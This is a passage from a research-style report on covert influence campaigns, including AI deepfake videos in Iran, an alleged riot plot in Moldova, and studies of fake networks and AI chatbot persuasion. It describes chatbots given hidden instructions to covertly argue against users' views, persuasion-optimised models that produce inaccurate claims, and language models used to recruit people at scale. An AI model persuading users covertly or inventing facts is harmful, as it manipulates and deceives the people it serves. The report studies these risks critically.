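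Even the view counts are doubtful evidence of interest among Iranians. The operators posted their material in X discussion groups, including one whose 17,600 members promise to follow one another back, and Fittarelli and colleagues suspect that they also paid for promotion. The counts also do not show how many viewers were in Iran, where the government blocks X and people need special software to reach it. Without this kind of help, the material drew few views. A video in which AI copies of three well-known Iranian singers called for an uprising had 466 views on YouTube about two months after its release.

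Fittarelli and colleagues thought an Israeli agency or its contractor most likely ran the network, with an American agency somewhat less likely and any other government unlikely. The posts closely followed the timing of Israeli strikes, and the accounts' activity fit office hours in the Middle East. The accounts also promoted an openly pro-Israeli account that posted its own AI video of the prison on fire four minutes after the first one. Israel's foreign minister shared the bombing video too, though he could have found it without any connection to the network.

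The timing is good but not conclusive evidence that the video's makers knew about the strikes in advance. The video appeared 48 minutes after the first strike, and current AI tools can make a short clip in much less time. Fittarelli and colleagues accept that a skilled team without advance knowledge might have made it in time, but think this improbable because the posts and the strikes coincided so often. They do not claim to have proved who was responsible.

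### The Iranian protests of 2025 and 2026

Six months later Iranians did protest in enormous numbers. They began on 28 December 2025 with shopkeepers in Tehran, after the currency fell to a record low, and the protests spread across the country. According to ISD's *Axis of amplification* (2026), even al-Manar, a news outlet linked to Iran's Lebanese ally Hezbollah, accepted that the cause was economic, although it blamed American sanctions. Iranians had also lived through five years of drought and a summer in which officials warned that Tehran might run out of water within weeks.

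The government shut down the internet on 8 January and killed large numbers of protesters. Rights groups had counted at least 3,428 deaths by mid-January. By 6 February, verified deaths had passed 6,000, and some estimates were above 36,500.

*AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction* (Chopra, 2026) reported that the monitoring company NewsGuard had found seven AI-made videos of the protests, with about 3.5 million views in total. One showed women smashing a vehicle of the Basij, the paramilitary force that helped put down the protests, and a single post of it had nearly 720,000 views. Another showed a protester renaming a street after President Trump. Supporters of the Iranian government made their own videos of large counter-protests that had not taken place.

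These videos probably did little to bring Iranians onto the streets. The protests had already gone on for eleven days when the shutdown began, and after that most people in Iran could not watch videos on X or TikTok. Any effect on people's behaviour was more likely in Washington or London than in Tehran. NewsGuard traced some of the clips to users in the United States. Its analysts thought the shutdown had created the demand for them, because people abroad wanted footage and little real footage was available.

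Iran's leaders said that foreigners had caused the unrest. On their English-language accounts, they barely mentioned it before 8 January, then used the word "riots" about six times as often as "protests". Russian state media repeated the accusation, and RT posted that foreign governments had paid protesters to commit atrocities. Iran's intelligence ministry released footage that it said showed agents of Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, arming people in the crowds.

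A government that is shooting its citizens has an obvious motive to call them foreign agents, so these statements carry little weight by themselves. But they are not absurd, because Trump had talked openly of coming to the protesters' aid, and PRISONBREAK shows that somebody had spent months covertly trying to start a revolt. Foreign agents may have been active in some places without anyone having good evidence of it.

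PRISONBREAK had posted about empty cash machines, unpaid salaries and water shortages since the summer, calling for an uprising throughout. The uprising came when the currency collapsed. The posts may have prepared people in some way, but the network struggled to find an audience without buying one, and Iranians could see food prices for themselves. The network is therefore unlikely to have caused the largest protests since the Islamic Republic was founded.

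### The alleged riot plot in Moldova

Moldova's authorities described a very different operation in September 2025, in which Russia relied on paid and trained men. Moldova has about 2.4 million people and lies between Romania and Ukraine, and its government wants to join the European Union. On 22 September, six days before a parliamentary election, police carried out 250 raids and detained 74 people on suspicion of planning "mass riots", AP reported.

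The Moldovan government said Russian military intelligence had organised camps in Serbia where young men trained with firearms and learned to break through police lines. Police said they had found weapons, grenades, batons, camouflage clothing and tens of thousands of euros. The Kyiv Independent reported that the men received about €400 each. Serbian authorities arrested two people and said that more than 150 Moldovan and Romanian citizens had trained there between 16 July and 12 September.

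Moldovan officials said the camps were part of a wider effort. They accused Ilan Shor, a fugitive Moldovan businessman, of channelling Russian money into the country to buy votes and pay anti-government protesters (Ernst, 2025, *Moldova dismantles Russia-trained network ahead of general election*). An earlier investigation, into similar training in Bosnia, began in 2024. According to the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), the recruits in that case included men with criminal records, whom the organisers had promised at least €400.

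Much less of the alleged Russian-backed riot plot in Moldova had been proved than the headlines suggested. Prosecutors sought 30-day custody for only 12 of the suspects, according to Radio Moldova's *Moldova accuses Russian security services of backing 'mass riots plot'*. The head of the police said some suspects had not known the real purpose of their trips. Russia denied any involvement.

Staff at the Serbian resort refused to let reporters in when they visited in early October, but RFE/RL's *Oasis Or Training Camp?* still added some independent evidence of the alleged training. Two shop assistants in the village remembered Russian-speaking customers from that time. A fitness app registered to an activist from Russia's ruling party recorded three morning runs in September, each starting near the resort's restaurant. A Montenegrin newspaper's security source had named the activist as an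 instructor. Moldovan police also released a video in which a suspect described being taught to use walkie-talkies and watching recordings of Russian rallies.

Together with the Serbian arrests, this makes it fairly likely that some kind of training took place. The evidence that Russian intelligence ran it, and that its purpose was rioting, came mainly from the Moldovan authorities, and no court had yet tested it when the reporters visited. The government had a political interest in the matter because an election was approaching, but that would also have been a natural time for a real plot.

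The election went ahead on 28 September without mass riots, and the governing party kept its majority. The police may have stopped a serious plan in time, or the plan may never have been capable of much. Because the police broke up the plot in advance, the outcome doesn't show what it would have achieved.

### Why organisers mattered more than posts

In the American cases, people turned out when someone local had asked them and arranged the details. The Internet Research Agency had millions of followers but still looked for a coordinator for each rally, because a fake persona can't collect a permit, carry a loudspeaker or talk to a reporter in the street. Ionov avoided this by finding a party with its own members and forty years of experience. In both cases, the participants already cared about the subject, and modest sums covered costs that might otherwise have stopped them. PRISONBREAK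 had more advanced content than either but no local organisers, and nobody has been able to identify a crowd that it brought out.

The comparison is not a fair test of content against organisation, because protesters in Tehran risked being shot, whereas those in Houston risked only an argument. An organiser might also have failed at Evin prison. An operation that worked through loyal local people and left no messages behind would look like an ordinary domestic protest, so it would not appear in any of these records.

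AI could be more useful for recruiting than for propaganda. The slowest part of the Internet Research Agency's work was messaging followers one by one, noticing who seemed keen, and keeping up a friendly persona until that person agreed to help. A language model could hold hundreds of these conversations at once, which would help with the step that took most of the effort in operations in the United States. The PRISONBREAK investigation found no sign that the operators tried this, and no known case shows that it works.

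Each extra recruit is another person who could expose the plot. The alleged Moldovan plot involved about 150 trainees in a country of 2.4 million, and the same proportion in the United States would be about 21,000 people. Paying them €400 each would cost less than €9 million, which any large state could afford, but keeping the plot secret would be harder. If each recruit independently had a 1 percent chance of going to the police, a group of 150 would have a 78 percent chance of including at least one informer, and a group of 21,000 would almost certainly include one.

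## Measurements of who saw covert campaigns and whether they changed

Most covert campaigns consist of posts rather than rallies, so researchers can't judge them by counting attendance. They have to find out how many real people saw the posts and whether seeing them changed what those people thought or did. The second task is much harder because operators choose whom to target and users choose whom to follow, so people who see a campaign already differ from people who don't. The main studies all concern campaigns aimed at Americans between 2016 and early 2021, before generative AI was in wide use.

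### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Only a platform has records of which posts each user saw, so outside researchers usually estimate exposure from the accounts that people follow. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026) uses Meta's own exposure counts. It covers 49 networks that Meta removed and that were active between late June 2020 and mid-February 2021. Meta classed 13 of them as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, its term for networks of fake accounts working together to manipulate public debate. The other 36 were apparently run for money, and mostly used American politics to draw people to websites that earned from clicks.

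Together the networks reached at least 37 million adult Facebook users in the United States, about 15 percent of those active on the site, and 3 million on Instagram. Meta counted a view whenever a post was visible for more than a quarter of a second, so many of these people may have scrolled past without reading. Facebook users who saw any of the networks' posts saw 4.8 on average over almost eight months, but most saw fewer because a small group saw many more.

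The researchers also had detailed records for volunteers. Among those who saw any of this content in the 41 days before the election, it made up an average of 0.3 percent of the political material they viewed on Facebook. If AI had made the networks ten times as visible, the average would have been only about 3 percent.

Three networks accounted for over 70 percent of the people reached, and the largest was American. Rally Forge, a marketing firm working for the conservative youth organisation Turning Point USA, ran fake profiles of Americans from many backgrounds and reached 13.4 million people. A profit-seeking group in Kosovo reached about 10.5 million with a hijacked comedy page and links to websites that copied Fox News articles. Another profit-seeking network reached 9.7 million.

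Foreign states' networks had far fewer viewers. The five Russian networks, which included operations by the Internet Research Agency and Russian military intelligence, had about 54,000 viewers between them, and the military intelligence network had fewer than 2,000. A Chinese network reached about 136,000. The comparison is a little unfair to the Russian networks, because Meta removed four of the five before it removed Rally Forge, but the American firm had nearly 250 times as many viewers as all five combined.

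Rally Forge's own accounts reached 1.3 million people. About 13 million saw its posts through reshares by ordinary users, including some who also saw them directly from its accounts. Only about 6 percent of the Facebook users who saw content from any of the 49 networks reshared it, but most of the audience for the largest networks saw the content through those reshares.

This finding gives some support to each side in the dispute over content and distribution. The sceptics are right that a network needs real people to spread its posts. But an operator doesn't have to befriend millions of them, because a small minority of keen users can do most of the sharing, and AI might help to find wording that they want to share. Rally Forge also had advantages that a foreign operator would struggle to copy. Its staff were Americans writing for an existing political movement, and it spent about $1.15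 million on Facebook ads.

The evidence on whether anyone changed is much weaker. Only two networks, from Kosovo and North Macedonia, reached enough of the roughly 73,000 volunteers for Appel and colleagues to analyse, and both were run for profit. People who had seen or engaged with the networks' posts were worse at telling true information from false and clicked on more partisan news. But when the researchers compared them with otherwise similar people, most of the differences disappeared.

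Two of the twelve comparisons remained statistically significant. In one, people who had engaged with a network were more confident that the election was legitimate. Neither result is strong evidence of an effect, since twelve tests will sometimes produce two such findings by chance. Appel and colleagues warn that they can neither establish an effect nor rule one out with their data, and they could not test Rally Forge this way.

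The whole study depends on Meta, which paid for it, decided which accounts belonged to a network and did not keep all the data. The counts leave out comments, which Rally Forge used heavily. The figure of 37 million is therefore a minimum and covers only one company's platforms.

### The Internet Research Agency on Twitter

The fullest study of the 2016 campaign followed 1,496 Americans who let researchers link their survey answers to their Twitter accounts. The polling firm YouGov questioned them in April 2016, in late October and again after the election. The researchers collected about 1.2 billion posts from the eight months before the vote, covering every account these people followed, and searched them for posts from accounts that Twitter had identified as foreign operations.

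About 63 percent of respondents had at least one Russian post in their feeds, which suggests a potential audience of about 32 million Americans. But 1 percent of respondents accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and 10 percent accounted for almost all of it. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed contained about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news organisations and 35 from politicians. In a typical week of that month, more than half of respondents had no Russian posts in their feeds.

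Most of the Russian posts reached people's feeds because ordinary users had retweeted them, much as happened on Facebook four years later. The campaign favoured Donald Trump, and its posts mainly reached people who needed little persuasion. Respondents who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did.

Because the same people answered each survey, the researchers could compare each person's later views with their earlier ones. They measured views on eight issues, such as a border wall and tariffs on China, along with ideology and how far apart people thought Trump and Hillary Clinton were. Exposure had no meaningful relationship with any of these. For 17 of 18 outcomes, the researchers could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, which would be six points on a 100-point scale with a standard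 deviation of 30.

They also found no meaningful relationship with voting. Their best estimate was that exposure had lowered Trump's vote among respondents by 0.18 percentage points, with a plausible range from a fall of 1.15 to a rise of 0.78. This makes a large effect unlikely but does not quite exclude one big enough to change the result, because Trump won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than 0.8 points each.

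That study measured polarization by how far apart people saw the two candidates. Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency’s impact on the political attitudes*, measured dislike of the other side's supporters. They used surveys from October and November 2017 of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. Respondents rated the other party from 0 to 100 and answered questions such as whether they would be unhappy if one of its members married into their family. The remaining outcomes were two measures of political ideology and two based on the political accounts each person followed.

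People who interacted with an Internet Research Agency account between the two surveys did not change detectably on any of the six outcomes. Interactions included liking or retweeting an account's posts, following the account, or having a friend who mentioned it. They made up about 0.1 percent of these people's likes, mentions and retweets. The people most likely to interact with the accounts paid close attention to politics and mostly followed accounts from their own side, so they may have had little room to become more partisan.

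The main weakness is that only 44 people had their first contact during that month, and they were compared with 1,106 others. A simple comparison of groups that size would reliably detect only differences of about 0.43 standard deviations or more. If ratings of the other party had a standard deviation of 20 points, that would be a shift of almost nine points, which is a lot to expect from a few tweets. Bail and colleagues used a more refined method, but they could still easily have missed a change of one or two points. They also found no effect in a larger test with 213 exposed people over about two years, but that test measured only how liberal or conservative people called themselves.

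The timing was also unfavourable to the Russians because Twitter had suspended many of their accounts in early 2017, cutting the number active each day from about 300 to 100.

### Ads that discouraged voting

The strongest evidence that a covert campaign changed behaviour is in *Targeted Digital Voter Suppression Efforts Likely Decrease Voter Turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026). More than 10,000 people installed a program that recorded every ad they saw online in the six weeks before the 2016 election. The researchers then checked state records to see which of them had voted.

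Some of the ads told people not to vote, most often by suggesting that a boycott would send a strong message. The advertisers used "Martin Luther King Jr." as a keyword to find non-white users. In closely contested states, those users received four times as many of these ads as their white neighbours, according to UW–Madison's *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities*. The university's alumni magazine, *On Wisconsin*, reported that people who saw the ads were 1.9 percent less likely to vote than people who did not.

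These people may have been less likely to vote anyway. An advertiser who wants to keep people at home will probably target those who are already disillusioned, and statistical adjustments can only partly correct for that. A summary of the same paper reports a drop in turnout of about 17 percent among the groups the ads targeted most precisely. An effect that size would be extraordinary for online advertising, which makes hidden differences between the groups more likely.

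Still, the study used records of the ads people's browsers displayed and official voting records, which the Twitter studies could not do. The Twitter posts mostly reached strong Republicans, while the Facebook ads targeted non-white voters, so the ads could have worked even though the tweets did not.

Only some of the ads came from the Internet Research Agency, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Did Racially-Targeted Ads Decrease 2016 Election Turnout?* (2026), so the result does not measure Russia's influence alone. Lower turnout among minority voters would seriously harm an election, but it would not help cause unrest, since the ads encouraged people to stay at home.

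### Russian ads and Black Lives Matter protests

Etudo, Yoon and Yaraghi, in *From Facebook to the Streets*, compared the Internet Research Agency's Facebook ads with protests by Black Lives Matter, the American movement against police violence towards black people. Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee had released 3,393 of the ads as scanned pages, and the researchers' software could read 2,471 of those ads. The researchers matched these with 1,921 protests that took place between August 2014 and May 2018, using a list that volunteers had compiled from news reports.

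A program sorted the ads' wording into ten topics, such as police brutality, immigration and gun rights. The researchers then estimated a model of this form:

log(expected protests) = b₀ + b₁ × views + b₂ × topic 1 + … + b₁₁ × topic 10

They ran it for the day the ads appeared and for periods of up to ten days before and after.

Ads about police brutality were associated with more protests in every period, most strongly on the same day. Several other topics were associated with fewer protests. The number of people who saw the ads had no clear relationship with protests in any version of the model. This counts somewhat against the idea that the ads were bringing people out, since widely seen ads would then be expected to coincide with more protests than ads that hardly anyone saw.

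The order of events also suggests that the agency was reacting. Protests peaked in the third quarter of 2016, and the agency's advertising surged in the fourth. Etudo and colleagues think its staff probably watched the news for police killings and then bought ads on the subject. The killings would then explain both the protests and the ads. They would also explain the protests that came after an ad, because protests over a death often last several days. The KGB similarly sought to exploit racial tension after the Los Angeles riots of 1965.

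The model does not establish causation in either direction, and Etudo and colleagues do not claim that it does. The daily protest counts varied far more than this type of model assumes, so its results are probably less certain than they look. The agency did draw some people to rallies it organised itself, but this study gives no good reason to credit the agency with the much larger protests over police violence.

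### What these studies could have missed

A survey measures averages, but violence can begin with very few people. If the Russian campaign on Twitter had pushed one in 10,000 of its 32 million viewers towards violence, that would be 3,200 people, enough to matter a great deal, yet the survey of 1,496 people would probably have missed them all. There is no evidence that this happened. But Fearon and Laitin noted that a guerrilla war needs few people, so an average change near zero is less reassuring about violence than about elections.

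Critics also argue that the researchers measured the wrong kinds of change. Bail and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure trust in society, which issues people thought important, or the behaviour of candidates and journalists. A covert campaign could work mainly by changing these. If hackers steal and publish a party's emails, reporters may write about them for weeks, and voters will hear the story without seeing a foreign account. A survey that counts posts from fake accounts would record no exposure for those voters.

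Each study also covers one company's platforms and a limited period. Nobody followed the same person across Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and private messages, though a story might gain credibility by appearing in several of these places. The attitude surveys mostly covered one to seven months, so a slow loss of faith in elections over ten years would hardly show up in them. Such a loss would also be very hard to trace to any particular campaign.

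The political scientist Jacob Shapiro takes a position between the critics and the sceptics in a talk summarised in *Disinformation* (2025), by the British research centre CREST. He considers direct exposure to these operations in the United States tiny, so he thinks any effect must come through other routes. He thinks research on persuasion suggests that small, short-lived effects are possible on less prominent issues. He also points out that researchers have barely studied campaigns in armed conflicts. This gap is serious because rumours seem most likely to lead to deaths there.

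All the campaigns in these studies came before AI could hold a convincing conversation, and nobody has measured what happens when a persona talks to the same person every week for a year. The results are a good guide to what AI could achieve by producing more posts of the same kind, but we can infer little from them about AI swarms, which would rely on personal relationships.

Shapiro also said in October 2025 that language models were not consistently repeating Russian propaganda when asked about it. Chatbots repeated the false story about James Talarico a year later, but that single counterexample does not overturn the results of a systematic test.

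### Domestic spending on AI-made ads in 2026

Foreign operators now compete with Americans who use the same tools and have far more money. *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026, Nieman Lab) cites a count from the journalism institute Poynter. The $187 million was more than 3,000 times the figure for 2024, and 90 percent of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. The multiple is so large partly because the 2024 total was small, at an implied figure of about $60,000.

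Such counts are rough. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) reports 164 ads by early September. Its researchers looked for disclaimers, followed news reports and had staff watch for images that seemed AI-made. They certainly missed some, because no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose their use of AI and 69 percent of the ads they found had no disclaimer. But they also counted ads that AI had only enhanced, and their spending total includes the full cost of showing them. By October the known total had risen to $137 million, according to Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026).

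Greenwood (2026) reported in *How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* that political advertisers spent more than $12 billion on the election, so even the $187 million spent on AI-made ads was only about 1.6 percent of the total.

No similar total exists for foreign campaigns, but older figures allow a rough comparison. At about $1.25 million a month, the Internet Research Agency's parent project would have taken more than twelve years to spend $187 million. If a thousand views of a political ad cost $40 (a figure chosen only for illustration), that money would buy about 4.7 billion views, compared with the 175 million that the 49 networks of 2020 got on Facebook.

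Spending is an imperfect measure of influence, because a covert network pays little or nothing for most of its views. Foreign operators can also make accusations that no American sponsor would want to put its name to, such as the claim of sexual abuse against Talarico. Storm-1516 risks only the loss of an X account when it does this, rather than the lawsuits and voter anger that an identifiable campaign would face.

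But foreign and domestic methods differ less than they seem to. A domestic campaign made its own deepfake of Talarico, and an American firm ran the most widely seen network of fake accounts in 2020. Americans already produce so much divisive material that a foreign operator may find it cheaper to spread that than to make its own.

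## Controlled experiments on persuasion by AI

Experiments avoid the main weakness of the Facebook and Twitter studies, because researchers randomly choose who receives a message. With enough participants, the groups are alike in other respects, so if their opinions later differ, the message is very probably the cause. Researchers have now run many such experiments with AI chatbots, mostly on paid volunteers.

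### What one conversation can change

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) collected 76,977 responses from adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and covered 707 issues. Across versions of the test, participants moved an average of 9.4 points further towards the model's position than people who had no persuasive conversation. Between 36 and 42 percent of the original effect remained a month after participants talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o.

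*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found that one-way messages persuaded people in experiments with 4,829 participants. In another study, GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, while tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one percentage point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage for tailored messages over a generic one but, unlike the GPT-4o study, found no clear advantage for interactive messages either.

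The models persuaded people mainly by supplying many factual-sounding claims. Hackenburg's team estimated that the most persuasive settings had an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. With these settings, the models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and almost 30 percent were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The falsehoods may not have helped, because a model that the researchers told to invent information became less accurate without becoming more persuasive. David Rand, a senior member of the team, thinks a model eventually runs out of accurate evidence and starts making claims up, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*.

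The researchers also made a small downloadable model about as persuasive as GPT-4o by optimising its replies for persuasion. A covert operator could run such a model privately.

Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to shift. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature*. In an experiment with about 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points before their countries' 2025 elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that roughly a third of the American effect remained after a month.

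Newer models appear to be more persuasive. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that two earlier Claude models were about as persuasive as videos, including real campaign ads. The seven models tested in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) were more persuasive than campaign ads.

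AI is now also more persuasive than human experts in text chats. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who could choose the issues and prepare in advance. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached.

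This is a problem for anyone running fake personas, because a supposed neighbour who sends 300 words within a second is obviously an AI. If the persona types like a human instead, it loses its persuasive advantage over skilled humans, and the operator's only remaining advantage would be the number of conversations.

The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after they had taken part. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero.

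### Signatures and donations

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 people in the UK, that measured action as well as opinion. Chatbots asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Participants who agreed had to enter their name and email address on a petition website. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, people also gave an extra 8 pence on average to the organisation behind the petition.

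The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Arguing from facts about the issue was among the best of eight approaches for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The researchers found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on signing. But they compared only 15 versions of the chatbot in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

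The more important result for unrest is that most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the petition, whereas opinions changed mostly among people who did not. A campaign might therefore mobilise sympathisers without first changing anyone's beliefs, much as the Internet Research Agency did with its rallies.

The immediate effect on donations was similar. In the study with human experts, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers gave participants a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, neither the canvassers nor the AI had a detectable effect.

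The fading of persuasive effects matters less for a protest than for a distant election, because an organiser needs people to be willing for only one evening. But none of these AI experiments asked anyone to attend a protest, which requires travel and may mean facing the police, rather than a minute at a desk to sign a petition.

### A chatbot with a hidden agenda

All these participants had agreed to discuss a topic the researchers had chosen. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a biased assistant for their own purposes. They built a chatbot resembling ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Everyone had four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version with secret instructions to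 argue against their views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1.2 points when the five-point scale is converted to 0–100. Some people who had used the ordinary assistant had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end, which moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 12 points. On a yes-or-no vote about a monthly payment of $1,500, the estimated shifts were 1 percentage point for the covert arguments, which could easily have been chance, and 21 points for the open conversation.

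The result was weak partly because the assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4 percent of the group's conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen any mention of it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the service. Even then, 40 percent of the group never saw it mentioned.

The effect was small partly because the assigned arguments rarely came up, but even among people who did receive them, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark in a chat about household budgets is much less persuasive than ten minutes of argument. Some users also seem to have noticed something, since the group rated the assistant as slightly more biased than others did and was less willing to recommend it.

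Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which they expected people to be easy to persuade, and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. Both choices should have made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary life. But they changed only the assistant's instructions, and a company that trained a model specifically for covert persuasion, or continued the persuasion for years, might have a larger effect. A foreign government would need control over an assistant that many people in the target country already used.

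### DCWeekly before and after AI

Most covert operators publish articles and posts rather than hold long conversations. DCWeekly, a Russian network's website that posed as an American news outlet, allows a rare comparison of one campaign before and after it adopted AI. Until September 2023, the site copied articles almost word for word, largely from the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit and Russia's state broadcaster RT. From 20 September, its operators used an OpenAI model to rewrite other outlets' stories. They left some of the model's notes in the published text, including an explanation that the article favoured Republicans.

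In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied 22,889 of the site's articles from April to November 2023. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its level in the site's busier earlier months. They used those months as the baseline because output had dropped shortly before the change, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have exaggerated the increase. They could not rule out that the operators had changed something else at the same time, such as their staffing.

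The researchers also concluded that the site covered a wider range of subjects. Their main measure is not ideal for this, because it averages the number of topics in each article. A site with one article on football, one on tax and one on Gaza would score low if each kept to its subject. But the operators did start drawing on more varied sources and writing more about guns and crime.

To test persuasiveness, the researchers showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, using ten from before the change and ten from after it, and asked whether they agreed with each article's main point. This followed the method of *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), which had found that an older model, GPT-3, could write persuasive propaganda. Both sets of articles increased agreement, with no significant difference between them, and readers found the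 site equally credible before and after the change. The operators therefore seem to have published more than twice as much without becoming less persuasive.

The study did not measure how many people read the extra articles. The site's best-known success was a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated it. Wack and colleagues think the operators carefully crafted stories like this one and used the rewritten news mainly to make the site look genuine. If so, AI helped make the story's source look credible, but the story spread because real people, some of them powerful, chose to repeat it.

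### Leaving Facebook and changing the feed

Other researchers have tested the effects of social media by changing people's access to it. Before the 2018 midterms, the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of American Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The users' views on policy became less polarized, but their dislike of the other party did not clearly fall.

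In 2020 Allcott joined a larger project that academics ran with Meta. The researchers studied about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users and paid some of them to stay off for the six weeks before the presidential election. Staying off had almost no effect on affective polarization or on whether people thought the election was legitimate, but it reduced their political activity, mainly online.

Other teams in the project let people stay but changed their feeds for three months. One ordered posts chronologically instead of by Meta's algorithm, another removed reshared posts, and a third cut content from like-minded sources by about a third. The changes noticeably altered what people saw, but none had a significant effect on polarization. The reshare result is especially relevant to covert campaigns because Rally Forge's network got most of its audience in 2020 from reshares. If removing all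 reshares for three months has little effect on polarization, adding a few from a foreign network probably has little effect as well.

These experiments have limits. Removing reshares for three months cannot undo ten years of using Facebook, and participants still lived among people whose feeds had not changed. Meta also took emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed may have been milder than usual. In a later experiment on X, researchers moved posts expressing hostility towards the other party up or down the feeds of about 1,250 people for ten days during the 2024 campaign. This changed participants' feelings about the other party by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

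Staying offline does not always calm people either. Researchers paid people in Bosnia and Herzegovina to leave Facebook during a week of genocide remembrance, and those who left came to think worse of other ethnic groups. The effect was concentrated among people whose offline contacts were mostly from their own group.

### From one person to a population

A large effect on one person can be a small effect on a country. A rough estimate is

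population shift = share reached × effect per person reached × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose a covert campaign reaches 15 percent of the population, about the share of American Facebook users who saw the fake networks of 2020. If it moves each person it reaches by 2 points on a 100-point scale and half the effect lasts, average opinion in the country shifts by 0.15 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.15 points. Only the 15 percent comes from a measurement, and 2 points is a high estimate for the effect of a few posts.

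The answer changes a great deal if people hold long conversations with a biased assistant they already use. The table assumes that half the population uses the assistant and that 40 percent of the effect remains after a month, in line with the results for GPT-4o. The last row uses data from Chen and colleagues, who tried to recruit people for a political chat through ads on Meta's platforms that offered $1. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ads, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

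| Scenario | Share reached | Effect (points) | Share lasting | Population shift (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Covert posts | 15% | 2 | 50% | 0.15 |
| Assistant that slips in arguments | 50% | 1.2 | 40% | 0.24 |
| Assistant that holds one long persuasive conversation with every user | 50% | 12 | 40% | 2.4 |
| Long conversations with people who answer an ad | 0.9% | 12 | 40% | 0.04 |

The second row counts every user as reached, because the 1.2-point average already includes people who never saw an argument. The 2.4-point shift in the third row could decide a close referendum, which is why the subject worries people. But it requires half the country to have a long political conversation with a chatbot. In late September 2026, only about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. If one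 person in 20 had the long conversation, the shift would be 0.24 points, the same as for the covert assistant.

The effect also fades. In the study with human experts, only about 15 percent of the AI's effect remained after five to ten months, which would lower the figure in the third row to 0.9 points. An assistant could repeat the conversation, but nobody has shown that the tenth conversation has as much effect as the first.

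Cost estimates depend just as much on how much of the laboratory effect carries over to real life. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading a voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 with video ads. This assumed that ads would keep only 1 percent of their laboratory effect in real life and that chatbots would keep all of it. The median expert they consulted expected ads to keep 14 percent. Applying that figure to both would make ads cheaper, at about $7 per voter compared with roughly $340 to $530 for chatbots. This is only an illustration, because the experts gave no such figure for chatbots.

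### From the laboratory to the street

*Weaponising AI* (Olejnik, 2026) uses the experiments by Lin and Hackenburg to argue that automated campaigns could influence voters continuously and at low cost, and may decide close elections. The calculation is consistent with such campaigns deciding an election when the margin is tiny, but it gives much less support to the idea that they could cause unrest.

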